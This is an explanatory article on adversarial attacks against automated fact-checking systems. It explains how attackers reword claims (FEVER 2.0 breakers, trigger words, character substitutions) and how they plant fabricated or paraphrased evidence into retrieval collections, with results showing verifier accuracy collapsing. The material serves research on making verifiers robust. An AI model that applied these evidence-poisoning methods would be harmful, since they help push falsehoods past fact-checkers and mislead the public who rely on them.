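# Adversarial attacks on automated fact verification through manipulated evidence

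## How an automated fact verifier works and where an attacker can reach it

An automated fact verifier is a program that decides whether written evidence supports or contradicts a written claim. It searches a collection of documents for passages relevant to the claim and returns a verdict of supported, refuted, or not enough information. Researchers build verifiers mainly to help journalists and moderators, who can manually check only a fraction of what people post online. In an adversarial attack, someone tries to make a verifier fail by feeding it text written for that purpose. Attackers have many opportunities to do this because outsiders write nearly all the text a verifier reads, including both the claims and the documents.

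### One claim from start to finish

*Adversarial Attacks Against Automated Fact-Checking* (Liu, Abuadbba and colleagues, 2025) divides a verifier's work into four stages: claim detection, evidence retrieval, verdict prediction and justification production. The false claim "Fiji's largest island is Kauai" can illustrate each stage. It comes from *FEVER* (Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues, 2018), which introduced the benchmark that most attack studies use.

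In claim detection, the software looks for sentences specific enough to check that could do harm if people wrongly believed them. The Kauai claim is specific enough, but believing it wrongly would probably harm no one. Benchmarks skip this stage and supply the claims to be verified.

Next, a component called the retriever searches the verifier's evidence collection, which may be a fixed set of documents, such as Wikipedia, or the open web. It scores each document for relevance to the claim and keeps the top few. The retriever in the original FEVER system compared words and pairs of adjacent words, gave more weight to those that are rare across the collection, and kept five Wikipedia pages. A second step, sentence selection, scored the sentences in those pages the same way and kept five. Newer retrievers use a neural network to turn each text into an embedding, which is a long list of numbers.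 Texts with related meanings have embeddings that are close together. *Fact2Fiction* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes two recent verifiers whose retriever returns the five texts nearest to each search query.

Suppose the selected sentences include "Kauai is the oldest Hawaiian Island", the evidence Thorne and colleagues suggest for refuting the claim. Finding that sentence takes some luck, because the claim does not mention Hawaii and the retriever has to reach it through the words "Kauai" and "island".

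The entailment check compares the selected sentences with the claim to determine whether the sentences, if true, support the claim, contradict it, or leave it open. A Hawaiian island is not in Fiji, so the verdict is "refuted". When several sentences are selected, the verifier also has to combine them. *The Fact Extraction and VERification (FEVER) Shared Task* (Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues, 2018) describes a contest in which the winning team joined the sentences into one text before classifying it, while another team classified each sentence separately and took a majority vote. To win such a vote, an attacker needs more of the selected sentences to support the false verdict than the correct one. Some verifiers then give a justification, a short explanation of how the evidence led to the verdict.

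Even without an attacker, retrieval caused most of the 2018 system's errors. The five pages it retrieved contained complete evidence for 55.30% of the claims that needed evidence, and the five sentences it selected from those pages did so for 44.22%. When the researchers supplied the right sentences, the entailment check classified 80.82% of claims correctly. They also reviewed 961 of the system's errors by hand, and in 58.27% of them the retriever had found no correct evidence. Retrievers have since improved, but a verifier still cannot use a sentence that its retriever missed, and its later steps treat whatever the retriever returns as evidence.

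### Why a false sentence passes

The true sentence "Kauai is the oldest Hawaiian Island" refutes the claim. Suppose an attacker adds a false sentence to the collection, "Kauai is the largest island in Fiji." The entailment check compares this sentence with the claim, and because the two state the same thing, the verdict changes to supported. The check is working correctly, since it only determines what follows from the evidence if the evidence is true. No step in the basic pipeline checks whether the evidence is true.

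A retriever that ranks sentences by the words they share with the claim will also put the false sentence first. It shares "Fiji", "largest", "island" and "Kauai" with the claim, while the true sentence shares only "island" and "Kauai". Other false evidence written to support a claim has the same advantage, because its author will naturally use the claim's words, whereas the author of an honest encyclopedia entry has never seen the claim.

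Thorne and colleagues told annotators to judge whether, given "only the selected sentences", they had strong reason to believe the claim. They avoided the labels "true" and "false" because they did not regard Wikipedia as the only source worth considering. They also wanted annotators to read the evidence literally. For example, they advised that a sentence calling Shakira a Colombian singer does not refute "Shakira is Canadian", because a person can hold two citizenships, so the right label is "not enough information". These rules are reasonable for a research task on a fixed copy of Wikipedia, even though, as they noticed, two of its pages disagreed on whether Pakistan's economy ranked 41st or 42nd in the world.

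In *Synthetic Disinformation Attacks on Automated Fact Verification Systems*, Du, Bosselut and Manning (2022) point out that the standard benchmarks assume a collection that contains only valid, factual text. This assumption becomes a problem once people want verdicts about the world, because real collections don't meet it. They give the example of the Croatian Wikipedia, which had a nationalist slant for at least ten years. They also found that planted documents lower verifiers' accuracy.

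The Kauai case is fairly favorable to the verifier, since plenty of true text about Kauai exists and some of it may reach the entailment check alongside the false sentence. Du and colleagues point to data voids, topics on which so little reliable text exists that nothing contradicts a planted text. Claims about recent events often fall into data voids because reliable reporting may not exist yet, and these are the claims people most want checked quickly.

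### FEVER, AVeriTeC and how researchers keep score

FEVER contains 185,445 claims. Annotators wrote them by restating or altering sentences from the opening sections of Wikipedia pages, for instance by negating a sentence or swapping one entity for another. Other annotators then labelled each claim as supported, refuted or not enough information. For supported and refuted claims, they also marked the sentences that justified the label.

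Interpreting the later experiments requires two scores, label accuracy and the FEVER score. Label accuracy is the share of claims that get the right verdict. For a supported or refuted claim, the FEVER score also requires the verifier to return at least one complete set of the sentences that annotators marked as sufficient evidence. Claims labelled "not enough information" need no evidence. One FEVER claim is that the Rodney King riots took place in the most populous county in the USA. Checking it takes two sentences, one placing the riots in Los Angeles County and one giving that county's population rank. If a verifier answers "supported" but returns only the first sentence, the claim counts towards its label accuracy but not its FEVER score.

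Label accuracy and FEVER score can differ widely. The original system reached 50.91% label accuracy and a FEVER score of 31.87%, while the winner of the 2018 contest reached 68.21% and 64.21%. A verifier that always answers "not enough information" gets a third of the claims right on both measures, because the test set has equal numbers of each label. A lower FEVER score after an attack is ambiguous, because the attack may have changed the verdict or may only have pushed one needed sentence out of the evidence.

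*AVeriTeC* (Schlichtkrull, Guo and Vlachos, 2023) contains 4,568 claims that 50 fact-checking organisations had investigated, unlike most of FEVER's claims, which nobody outside a laboratory had asked about. Annotators broke each investigation into questions, 2.6 per claim on average, answered them from web pages, and wrote a justification for the verdict. The dataset adds a fourth verdict, which covers claims whose sources conflict and accurate claims that mislead by leaving out context. The evidence had to predate the claim so that a verifier could not look up the journalists' conclusion. However, about 6% of answers in the development set, which researchers use for tuning and for many attack experiments, still came from a fact-checking site.

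For a contest on the same data, described in *The Automated Verification of Textual Claims (AVeriTeC) Shared Task*, Schlichtkrull, Chen and colleagues (2024) supplied a fixed store of web pages for each claim, with 955 pages on average. They scored entries much as FEVER does, except that a verifier's questions and answers need only resemble the annotators' closely enough (a score of at least 0.25 on METEOR, a measure of text similarity), because the same fact appears in many places on the web. Researchers can also use the store to study attacks, by adding texts to it and rerunning a verifier under identical conditions, without putting anything false online. Its five most common sources are the US National Center for Biotechnology Information, Wikipedia, Quora, the *New York Times* and CNN, and almost anyone can write on Wikipedia and Quora.

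Two smaller benchmarks appear in some experiments. SciFact pairs 1,409 expert-annotated scientific claims with a collection of 5,183 research abstracts. COVID-Fact has 4,086 claims about the pandemic. The true ones come from a Reddit forum, and the false ones were made by automatically changing key words.

### From trained classifiers to language models that search

In the 2018 contest, every team that described its system checked entailment with a classifier it had trained on labelled pairs of claims and evidence. In the 2024 contest, twelve of the fifteen teams that published descriptions had a large language model produce the verdict instead. The other three used BERT or a close relative, which are smaller language models that researchers train further into classifiers, and none of the three finished in the top ten. Most teams in 2024 also searched differently. They had a language model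 write questions about the claim and then searched for the answers, and several of the highest-ranked teams reported that searching for the claim itself worked much worse.

The winning system, InFact, scored 63%, compared with 11% for the organisers' baseline. The organisers later found that the store had included human fact-checkers' own articles about some of the claims, so the entrants' scores are probably a little too high.

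He and colleagues call InFact and a later system, DEFAME, agentic. An agentic fact-checker splits a claim into questions, searches for each one and combines the answers. InFact writes all its questions at the start, while DEFAME plans each new search based on what it has found so far. He and colleagues also mention bots on X, such as Grok and AskPerplexity, which give a verdict with reasons to any user who asks.

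A language model may well spot the false sentence about Fiji without evidence, since its training data mentions Kauai many times, but its memory is less reliable for the claims that fact-checkers deal with. *ClaimCheck* (2025) compares several systems on the 500 development claims of AVeriTeC. GPT-4o with no evidence got 53.2% of verdicts right, less than the 61.0% a program would get by answering "refuted" every time. InFact, which runs the same model with evidence retrieved from the store of web pages, got 72.4%. The best system in the comparison, HerO, reached 75.2% with an open model, Llama 3.1. InFact differs from bare GPT-4o in more than its access to evidence, but most of the gain probably comes from the retrieved text, which an attacker can write.

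GPT-4o dates from 2024, and much stronger models have replaced it by late 2026, so these percentages are out of date. Better recall of training data should help with settled facts, such as the location of Kauai, but should help least with claims about the past week.

### What the attacker writes, knows and wants

Liu and colleagues sort attacks by the input that the attacker manipulates. In a claim attack, the attacker manipulates only the claim, rewording or composing it so that the verifier errs, for example by using an obscure alias for a well-known person. In an evidence attack, the attacker manipulates only the evidence, either by placing false text where the retriever will find it (planted evidence) or by altering true evidence so that the verifier can no longer find or use it (camouflaged evidence). In the third category, the attacker supplies both the claim and the evidence.

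The survey counts 38 claim attacks, 13 evidence attacks (its summary table lists 14) and two attacks on pairs. Seventeen of the 38 claim attacks come from a single benchmark, FactEval, and are small edits that are easy to invent, such as swapped letters, repeated words or digits spelled out, so the counts should not be read as a measure of danger. Within each category, the survey also classifies attacks by the component they disturb, retrieval or the verdict, and by the size of the edit, from single characters to whole articles. Of the claim attacks, 22 change characters or words and 16 generate new sentences.

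The two attacks on claim-evidence pairs seem to me more like diagnostic tests than anything a real adversary would do, since few people control both the claim and the evidence collection.

In one study, researchers rewrote FEVER examples to state the opposite fact while keeping the relation between claim and evidence the same. One verifier's accuracy fell from 81.8% to 58.7%. It had evidently relied on patterns in the dataset, where phrases like "did not" tended to occur with a particular verdict, instead of on the evidence.

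Attackers also differ in what they know. In a white-box attack, they have access to the victim system's internals, such as its retriever's weights. In a black-box attack, they know neither the weights nor the internal design, but they may still be able to query the system. He and colleagues, for example, let their attacker submit the target claim beforehand and read the verdict and justification, as any user of a public service could. Attackers without access to the internals can also build a surrogate model, which is their own retriever or verifier that stands in for the victim's. They write many candidate texts, keep the ones that fool the surrogate, and hope those texts also fool the victim.

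Planting experiments usually assume that the attacker can add texts to the collection but cannot delete any. He et al. defend this assumption by noting that AVeriTeC's pages come from 397,491 sources, including user-generated platforms. The poisoning rate is the share of the collection that the attacker wrote, but He et al. calculate it separately for each claim, as a percentage of that claim's clean texts, which average 823. A rate of 1% therefore means about eight short texts per claim, whereas 1% of FEVER's collection of 5.4 million documents would be about 54,000.

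The attacker may want a false claim endorsed, a true claim rejected, or no verdict at all. The last is easier, since keeping the decisive sentence out of the search results can be enough. Papers usually report an attack success rate, the share of targeted claims on which the verifier gives the verdict the attacker wanted, but the denominator varies. He and colleagues count only claims that the verifier judged correctly before the attack, which for DEFAME left 269 of 500. An attack that reversed 100 of those verdicts would have a success rate of 37%, or 20% if all 500 claims were counted. They also count only full reversals as successes. A change from "supported" to "not enough information" counts instead toward the system fail rate, which covers every wrong verdict that the attack causes.

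## The FEVER 2.0 contest and attacks that reword the claim

The first organised attacks on fact verifiers changed only the claims, not the evidence. They took place in 2019 at FEVER 2.0, a contest in which some teams built verifiers and others wrote claims to defeat them. *Towards Linguistically Generalizable NLP Systems* (Ettinger, Rao and colleagues, 2017) had already described a contest of this kind for other language tasks.

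### Builders, breakers and fixers

*The Second Fact Extraction and VERification (FEVER2.0) Shared Task* (Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues, 2019) describes three phases. Builders submitted verifiers trained on FEVER. Breakers then attacked eight systems: three new ones, the four best from 2018 and the original baseline. Their goal was to break most of the systems, according to *TMLab* (Niewinski, Pszona and Janicka, 2019). Twice a day, breakers could test 50 claims on the organisers' server, which returned each system's FEVER score. Each breaker then submitted up to 1,000 new claims, with equal numbers for each verdict. Fixers used half of the breakers' claims to improve a verifier, and the organisers kept the other half as a hidden test.

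Breakers supplied the correct verdict for each of their own claims, so a careless breaker could have scored well just by mislabelling them. The organisers therefore checked the claims by hand. A claim counted as correct if it was grammatical, had the right label and followed FEVER's annotation rules. The share of an attacker's claims that pass this check is the correctness rate, $c_a$, and it enters the formula for the attack's potency:

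$$\text{Potency}(a) = c_a \times \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{s \in S}\bigl(1 - f_{s,a}\bigr)$$

Here $S$ is the set of verifiers and $f_{s,a}$ is the FEVER score of verifier $s$ on the claims of attacker $a$. The sum divided by $|S|$ is the average failure rate, which is multiplied by the correctness rate.

The entry by Youngwoo Kim and James Allan shows how much correctness affects potency. *DeSePtion* (Hidey, Chakrabarty and colleagues, 2020) reports that the verifiers failed on 79.66% of Kim and Allan's claims, but only 64.71% of the claims were correct, so their potency was 0.6471 × 79.66%, or about 51.5%. The organisers' own simple attack had a failure rate of 60.34% and a correctness rate of 82.33%, which gives a potency of 49.7%. Kim and Allan's entry therefore led by about 19 points in failure rate but only about two in potency.

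A verifier's resilience is its average FEVER score across the attackers, weighted by their correctness rates:

$$\text{Resilience}(s) = \frac{\sum_a c_a f_{s,a}}{\sum_a c_a}$$

Suppose a verifier scores 30% against an attacker whose claims are 90% correct and 60% against one whose claims are 50% correct. Its resilience is (0.9 × 30 + 0.5 × 60) / 1.4, or about 41%, which is lower than the plain average of 45% because the attacker with more correct claims gets more weight.

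All eight verifiers did much worse on the breakers' claims than on the ordinary test. The 2018 winner had a FEVER score of 64.21% and a resilience of 30.47%. Ordinary scores also predicted resilience poorly. Papelo and GPLSI had nearly equal FEVER scores (57.36% and 58.07%), but Papelo's resilience was 37.31%, the highest of all, and GPLSI's was 19.63%. Only Hidey's team entered the fixing phase, and it raised its verifier's resilience from 32.92% to 36.61%, a small gain for a team that had seen half of every attacker's claims and written many of them itself.

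Potency can overstate how dangerous an attack is because it uses the FEVER score, which counts a correct verdict with incomplete evidence as a failure. On Hidey's claims that needed evidence from several pages, the verifiers averaged 51.64% label accuracy but a FEVER score of only 31.54%, so the verdict was still correct in many of the attack's apparent successes.

### What the breakers exploited

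For the organisers' simple attack, Thorne and Vlachos (2019) wrote 65 rewriting rules, described in *Adversarial attacks against Fact Extraction and VERification*. They looked for the most common phrases in FEVER claims, such as "directed by", and found less usual ways to say the same thing. This required knowing how FEVER's annotators tended to write, but not how any verifier worked. One rule turns "Bullitt is a movie directed by Phillip D'Antoni" into "There is a movie directed by Phillip D'Antoni, it is called Bullitt." Both are false, since D'Antoni was the producer. Other rules negate the claim, which reverses the correct verdict. On the rewritten claims, six verifiers lost between 11 and 29 percentage points of accuracy.

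Stronger attacks combined facts from several pages. Hidey and colleagues took the claim "The Nice Guys is a 2016 action comedy film" and added "directed by a Danish screenwriter known for the film Lethal Weapon". To check the longer claim, a verifier has to identify the director, Shane Black, and then find his page, though the claim doesn't name him. Builders had little reason to prepare for this, because 83% of the supported and refuted claims in FEVER's development set need only one piece of evidence. An earlier verifier by Hidey and a coauthor found all the evidence for 86% of claims that needed one sentence, 17% of those that needed two and 3% of those that needed more.

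Niewinski's team, TMLab, automated the mixing with a modified GPT-2, an early language model, which wrote claims from the text of two linked Wikipedia pages. People then labelled the claims. The team also made claims by rewriting Wikipedia sentences in words borrowed from other texts. On nine of these rewritten claims, the verifiers gave the correct verdict 43% of the time but never found the complete evidence. TMLab's potency of 66.83% was the highest among qualifying breakers.

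The verifiers did even worse on claims about the sizes of regions, which Kim and Allan wrote from a template called SubsetNum. If a county lies in Ohio and Ohio is smaller than Texas, then the county is smaller than Texas, but the verifiers could not combine facts in this way. Their verdicts were wrong 84% of the time on average, compared with 67% for random guessing among three verdicts. Liu and colleagues credit this attack to Hidey's team, but the contest report lists it under Kim and Allan. The 84% figure comes from 38 claims written from one template, so it shows a specific weakness but is weak evidence about numerical claims in general.

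Hidey's team worked on dates instead. They changed "in 2001" to "4 years before 2005", for example, and wrote claims that compared two events, such as the claim that Indiana Territory's first governor was still alive when Indiana gained statehood. Adding hand-written date arithmetic to their verifier raised label accuracy on the reworded dates from 31% to 54%, but accuracy on the event comparisons stayed at 3%. In one case, the improved verifier found the right pages about the hockey player Bobby Orr and the 1976 Canada Cup but failed to infer that Orr was born before the tournament began.

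Attackers can also exploit names, because retrievers depend on them. The claim "Honeymoon is a major-label record by Elizabeth Woolridge Grant", which uses the singer Lana Del Rey's legal name, led Hidey's first verifier to an unrelated page titled "Honeymoon". Kim and Allan replaced well-known names with obscure aliases or with general words, such as "university" for "Harvard University". Using general words can easily change the claim's meaning. The contest report gives no scores for either kind of replacement because it covers only attack types with more than five claims that passed the correctness check.

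A retriever can also fail when nobody is attacking it. Liu and colleagues report an experiment in which Byeongchang Kim and colleagues (2021) used a language model trained on conversations to rewrite FEVER claims in an informal style, much closer than the originals to how people write on social media. One retriever's recall, the share of the needed pages that it found, fell from 90% to 72.2%, so it missed nearly three times as many pages.

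### Verdicts guessed from the claim alone

Some attacks succeeded with a few added words. Atanasova, Wright and Augenstein (2020) searched for triggers, short strings of words that push a verifier towards a chosen verdict when appended to a claim. In *FACTEVAL*, Mamta and Cocarascu (2025) explain that the attacker starts with arbitrary words, uses the model's internal calculations to estimate which replacements would make the chosen verdict more likely, and repeats the process. This requires white-box access to the victim model or a surrogate. A trigger such as "not" would change the claim's meaning and make the new verdict correct, so Atanasova and her coauthors aimed for fluent claims that kept their original label. According to Liu and colleagues, the attack worked best at turning "supported" into "refuted".

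An added word should hardly matter to a verifier that compares the claim with the evidence, but Schuster and colleagues (2019) found that FEVER's verifiers often did not need to make that comparison. A classifier they trained on the claims alone performed competitively with leading verifiers that used both claims and evidence. Phrases such as "did not" were enough to predict the label.

To expose this, Schuster and colleagues built symmetric sets of claims and evidence. Take the claim "Oscar Isaac did not act in X-Men" and evidence that he did, which refutes it. The researchers would then write a second claim, that he did act in X-Men, and a second piece of evidence, that he never appeared in it. The second evidence refutes the second claim. Swapping the evidence between the claims produces two more pairs, both labelled "supported":

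| | Evidence: he acted in it | Evidence: he never appeared in it |
|---|---|---|
| Claim: he did not act in it | refuted | supported |
| Claim: he acted in it | supported | refuted |

Each claim now appears once with each verdict. A verifier that ignores the evidence gives the same answer both times, so it can get at most half of the four pairs right, whatever it has learned about phrases like "did not". On this test, mentioned in the previous section, one verifier's accuracy fell to 58.7%, not far above the 50% expected from random guessing. Other researchers later trained verifiers on contrasting evidence of this kind.

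### FactEval and the language models

Modern language models don't learn their task from FEVER's annotators, so they might have avoided these weaknesses. Mamta and Cocarascu tested three small models, Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 7B, along with a BERT classifier trained on FEVER. They applied 17 manipulations to about 10,000 claims (they count 16, but their list of examples has 17) and gave the models the relevant evidence, so the models didn't have to retrieve it. "LEET" was usually the most damaging manipulation. It replaces letters with similar-looking digits or symbols, so "Scandal" becomes "5candal". The table shows accuracy in percent when the language models received instructions but no worked examples.

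| Change to the claim | Llama | Mistral | Gemma | BERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57.4 | 72.7 | 77.4 | 94.0 |
| Numbers written as words | 47.2 | 70.2 | 74.7 | 81.6 |
| "and true is true" added three times | 44.7 | 66.5 | 74.1 | 80.3 |
| Adjacent letters swapped | 39.1 | 65.7 | 70.4 | 71.9 |
| Word order shuffled | 35.7 | 60.3 | 65.0 | 73.2 |
| LEET, half of the characters | 37.5 | 46.6 | 50.9 | 48.7 |

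Better prompting raised accuracy on unaltered claims but did not make the models robust. With a few worked examples, Mistral got 83.8% of unaltered claims and 43.0% of the LEET claims right. When asked to reason step by step, it got 81.1% of the unaltered claims and 42.7% of the LEET claims right.

The edits themselves probably don't explain all of the measured drop in accuracy. Six mild edits to the claims, including contractions, synonyms and repeated words, all left BERT with between 81.2% and 81.8% accuracy. Such different edits are unlikely to each lower accuracy by 12 to 13 points by coincidence, so the altered test sets may share some other difference from the original one. It is therefore safer to compare the edits with one another than with the unaltered claims, and LEET still lowers accuracy far more than the mild edits do. However, a claim with half its letters replaced is also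 hard for people to read, which makes it less useful to anyone who wants to spread it. Shuffling the words of a claim can even change its meaning.

In the examples Mamta and Cocarascu give, the models often changed their verdict from "supported" or "refuted" to "not enough information". This helps an attacker keep a false claim from being labelled "refuted", but it doesn't get the claim labelled "supported".

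Larger models handle some changes much better. Aarnes and Setty (2026), in *Towards Robust Numerical Claim Verification*, made true claims false by changing their numbers, for example an unemployment rate of "3.5%" to "six percent", and again supplied the right evidence. GPT-5.4 Pro recognised as false 90% of the claims with a random new number and 86% of those with a different number written out in words. Its average was lower, at 74%, because it caught 39% of claims with an inverted number and 17% of those with the number replaced by "#" symbols. The last result is debatable, since a claim with a missing number seems unverifiable rather than false, and the models could only answer true or false.

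In the same study, a small model trained only on ordinary claims classified 96% of unaltered true claims correctly but only 9% of the falsified ones. It apparently used almost everything in a claim except the number. This is close to what Schuster and colleagues found seven years earlier, and it suggests that training on a benchmark can still teach a model to neglect the evidence.

Language models can also write the attacks, which makes the correctness check from 2019 important again. In *AtomEval*, Cen (2026) had several models reword false FEVER claims to fool a Llama-based verifier, with the evidence in view. One claim dated the film *Reign Over Me* to 2010 instead of 2007. A valid rewording has to keep the wrong year, but Mistral 7B changed it to 2007, so a verifier that accepts this version has made no mistake about the year. Annotators judged 217 of 420 rewordings (52%) invalid.

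Cen then built an automatic check for whether the reworded claims kept their meaning, and recalculated the success rates. For one style of attack, Mistral's fell from 56% to 34%, and GPT-4's from 8% to 6%. The check itself makes errors, so the corrected rates are approximate. Even so, GPT-4 was the weaker attacker despite being the more capable model, perhaps because it preserved the false statement more faithfully and the verifier could still recognise it. Published success rates for reworded claims are probably too high when nobody has checked that the claims kept their meaning.

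### What these tests assume

All these experiments assume that the evidence is true. FactEval and the study by Aarnes and Setty give the model the right passages, and FEVER 2.0 had verifiers search a fixed copy of Wikipedia that the organisers treated as reliable. An attacker who can only reword a claim is therefore limited, because the text that refutes it is still in the collection, and a better retriever or entailment check may find and use that text. The breakers' successful attacks mostly showed builders where such improvements were needed.

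The contest was also meant mainly to diagnose weaknesses in verifiers. A breaker could score as much with a true but complicated claim about a territorial governor as with a false claim that a verifier labelled as true, although only the false claim would interest someone spreading misinformation. Later attackers have had more practical aims, such as rewording claims to disrupt a fact-checker's web search. The FEVER 2.0 organisers knew that their contest was sheltered from real-world conditions, and Thorne and colleagues named information from "real-world untrusted sources" as a subject for future work.

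## Fabricated documents added to the evidence

In 2022, Du and colleagues published a test of verifiers whose evidence collection contained planted text. They left the claims unchanged and had language models write false evidence for them. Their Adversarial Addition attack added whole fabricated documents to the collection, while Adversarial Modification added a false sentence to a real article. People already make such edits by hand. Du and colleagues mention employees of a medical device company who edited Wikipedia articles to make treatments that used its product look better.

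### Ten fabricated articles per claim

For the first attack, Du and colleagues used Grover, a language model trained on news. Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues built it to study machine-written propaganda in *Defending Against Neural Fake News* (2019). Given a headline, Grover writes the rest of the article. Du and colleagues entered each claim as the headline, named wikipedia.com as the publisher and generated ten articles. They then split the articles into paragraphs to match the short texts in FEVER's collection.

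The attack targeted the refuted and "not enough information" claims in FEVER's development set, about 13,300 in all. It added 995,829 fabricated paragraphs, about 75 per claim, which made up 16% of the enlarged collection. That share is high only because the attack covered thousands of claims at once. An attacker targeting one claim would add about 75 paragraphs to the original 5.4 million.

Grover's articles did not always support the whole claim. One claim is that Starrcade, an annual professional wrestling event, began in 1988. Wikipedia refutes this by describing the 1988 event as the sixth. Grover's article called Starrcade a monthly event held between 1988 and 2003, which supports the false date but contradicts the word "annual".

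The verifiers in the FEVER test find documents by looking up the names in a claim through Wikipedia's own search interface, which returns only real pages. Du and colleagues therefore needed a rule to decide which fabricated paragraphs a verifier would have found. They looked up the Wikipedia pages associated with each claim and with each fabricated paragraph, and passed the paragraph to the verifier if the two lists overlapped. The verifiers then worked as usual, with a sentence selector ranking sentences from the real and fabricated paragraphs together and keeping the top five. This rule assumes that an attacker could get a page onto Wikipedia under a title containing the right name, and that no editor would remove it in time. The FEVER results therefore show what happens once a verifier has found fabricated documents, but provide much less evidence about how hard it is to get a verifier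 to find them.

### How far accuracy fell

Du and colleagues tested CorefBERT, KGAT and MLA, three highly ranked verifiers with public code. The table shows each verifier's label accuracy on the attacked claims, in percent.

| Evidence | CorefBERT | KGAT | MLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original Wikipedia text | 73.05 | 70.76 | 75.92 |
| With one planted sentence retrieved | 34.80 | 34.08 | 60.93 |
| With all planted text available | 28.59 | 29.02 | 51.86 |
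| Planted text only | 21.18 | 23.43 | 29.05 |

With all the planted text available, CorefBERT and KGAT did worse than random guessing among three verdicts, which would be right 33% of the time. Their results are not independent, because CorefBERT is KGAT's verification model with a different language model inside (Abdelnabi and Fritz, 2022, *Fact-Saboteurs*). Many of CorefBERT's verdicts changed to "supported", as an attacker would want, and other changes were rare.

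A single planted sentence in the retrieved evidence caused most of the damage, accounting for 38 of the 44 points that CorefBERT lost and 37 of KGAT's 42. The attacker had still written ten articles, however, so this result does not show that writing just one sentence would have worked as well. Giving the verifier more to read did not reduce the effect. When KGAT read ten sentences instead of five, with one of them planted, it still lost about 24 points on refuted claims, and its loss on the others rose slightly, from 49.5 to 50.8 points.

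Accuracy might also have fallen because the planted sentences pushed real evidence out of the five available places. To check this, Du and colleagues replaced the planted sentences with random ones from FEVER's collection. KGAT then lost 6.6 points on refuted claims, compared with 30.1 with the planted sentences, and 7.7 points on "not enough information" claims, compared with 53.4. Most of the damage therefore came from the content of the planted sentences rather than from displacement.

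A more serious objection is that Grover copied the claim word for word in about 20% of cases. Verifiers can easily accept a copied claim as supporting evidence, and they did get these claims wrong more often. Abdelnabi and Fritz note that this may have inflated the attack's success. Even if CorefBERT got every one of those claims wrong, its overall accuracy of 28.59% would mean 35.7% on the remaining claims, still less than half of its original accuracy. Under the same assumption, MLA's accuracy on the remaining claims would be 64.8%, which would reduce its loss from 24 points to about 11. Copying therefore cannot explain the large drops in accuracy for CorefBERT and KGAT, but it could explain around half of MLA's loss.

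Even when Grover did not copy the claim, it was given the claim's exact wording. Du and colleagues acknowledge that a real campaign might spread the same falsehood in different words, so its texts would match the claim less closely. This matters less when the attacker also writes the claim that people will later check.

### Why MLA held up better

MLA's sentence selector may have been better at ignoring text that was merely on the right topic. Developers train a selector on examples of evidence (positives) and non-evidence (negatives). Most negatives teach it little because they are easy to reject, such as a sentence about rivers when the claim is about wrestling. A hard negative looks relevant but does not help to check the claim, such as a sentence about a wrestler who lost at Starrcade in 1998. *BERT for Evidence Retrieval and Claim Verification* (2019) describes a direct way to find hard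 negatives, which is to score 64 negatives at a time and train on the 16 that the model gets most wrong.

In *A Multi-Level Attention Model for Evidence-Based Fact Checking*, Kruengkrai, Yamagishi and Wang (2021) used a method for MLA that took fewer resources. They took some negative examples from the pages that contained the true evidence, and two more from each page the document search returned. Many of those pages were irrelevant despite their high ranking, so the selector learned from the same sort of near misses it would meet in use. Much of Grover's text probably consists of near misses too. Planted sentences made up 50.1% of the sentences MLA's selector chose, compared with 62.5% for KGAT's.

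To find out how much the selector mattered, Du and colleagues swapped the two systems' selectors and measured accuracy under attack again:

| Sentence selector | Entailment check | Refuted claims | "Not enough information" claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| MLA | MLA | 71.84 | 31.87 |
| KGAT | MLA | 23.42 | 30.24 |
| MLA | KGAT | 49.89 | 18.18 |
| KGAT | KGAT | 42.45 | 15.59 |

On refuted claims, MLA's entailment check lost 48 points when it used KGAT's selector, but KGAT's check gained only 7 points from MLA's selector. A selector that was simply better at rejecting fakes should have helped KGAT more. Du and colleagues suspect that each entailment check had adapted to its own selector during training and does badly with sentences from another. Kruengkrai and colleagues did train MLA's entailment check on its own selector's choices, including the mistaken ones, which fits this explanation. Some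 of the 48-point loss may therefore come from the mismatch and would occur without any attack.

Hard negatives are a plausible part of the explanation, but they offer limited protection because a planted sentence that directly states the claim looks just like the positive examples a selector learns to prefer. On "not enough information" claims, MLA's entailment check did about equally badly with either selector.

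### A false sentence in a real article

In Adversarial Modification, Du and colleagues used Pegasus, a paraphrasing model, to reword each claim, and appended the result to real articles relevant to it. For comparison, they also made cruder edits, replacing names and numbers in the claim or swapping words for their opposites. For the claim that Damon Albarn's debut album came out in 2011, Pegasus produced a version beginning "His debut album", while the cruder method named a different musician and gave the year as 202. A person would dismiss the second version as irrelevant, so it tests whether any change to the evidence is enough to disrupt a verifier.

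| Sentence added to the article | CorefBERT | KGAT | MLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73.05 | 70.76 | 75.92 |
| Claim with key words replaced | 53.83 | 42.82 | 60.93 |
| Paraphrase of the claim | 32.62 | 37.22 | 52.72 |
| The claim itself | 4.78 | 11.90 | 25.17 |

The paraphrases did about as much damage as Grover's articles, and editing several articles worked better than editing one. When the researchers appended the claim itself, CorefBERT's accuracy fell to 4.78%. They treat this as an upper limit on the attack, but an attacker would need no skill to do it, only the claim's wording. The paraphrases were probably weaker than the exact claim because they often lost details. For example, a sentence about "his" album matches the claim less well because it does not name Albarn.

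The cruder edits also lowered accuracy considerably, even though they were not written to support the claim. They reduced KGAT's accuracy on "not enough information" claims to 16.74%, compared with 22.70% for the paraphrases. Lower accuracy does not always mean the attacker got the desired verdict, since some of these verdicts may have changed to "refuted". On refuted claims, the cruder edits raised MLA's accuracy from 78.71% to 81.83%, perhaps because a clashing name or number looks like a contradiction.

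### Targeted text and ordinary news

Verifiers that search the web already retrieve plenty of unreliable text, so Du and colleagues compared Grover's output with what was already online. They used Media Cloud, a tool for collecting news, to gather English-language articles published since January 2018 that contained a claim's keywords, with at least one in the title. This gave them 74 million documents, about 75 times as many as Grover had generated. Adding these documents to the evidence reduced accuracy only slightly, from 73.05% to 70.44% for CorefBERT and from 70.76% to 67.10% for KGAT.

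The verifier retrieved at least one news article for 99% of claims, and at least one Grover document for 87%. At the next step, however, the selection rate was only 17% for sentences from the news, compared with 65% for sentences from Grover. For the Starrcade claim, the crawl found a sentence about the wrestler Goldberg, whose winning streak ended there in 1998. The sentence mentions Starrcade but not when the event began. Because a verifier keeps only five sentences, a few articles that address the claim directly influence it more than a million loosely related ones. Even when all five sentences came from the news, accuracy fell less than with Grover's text, because the entailment check found little in them that supported the claim.

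Few people have any reason to lie about when Starrcade began, so most of the crawled text in this comparison was probably just irrelevant. The comparison therefore does not show that human-written disinformation is harmless. Du and colleagues expect the gap to be smaller for contentious claims.

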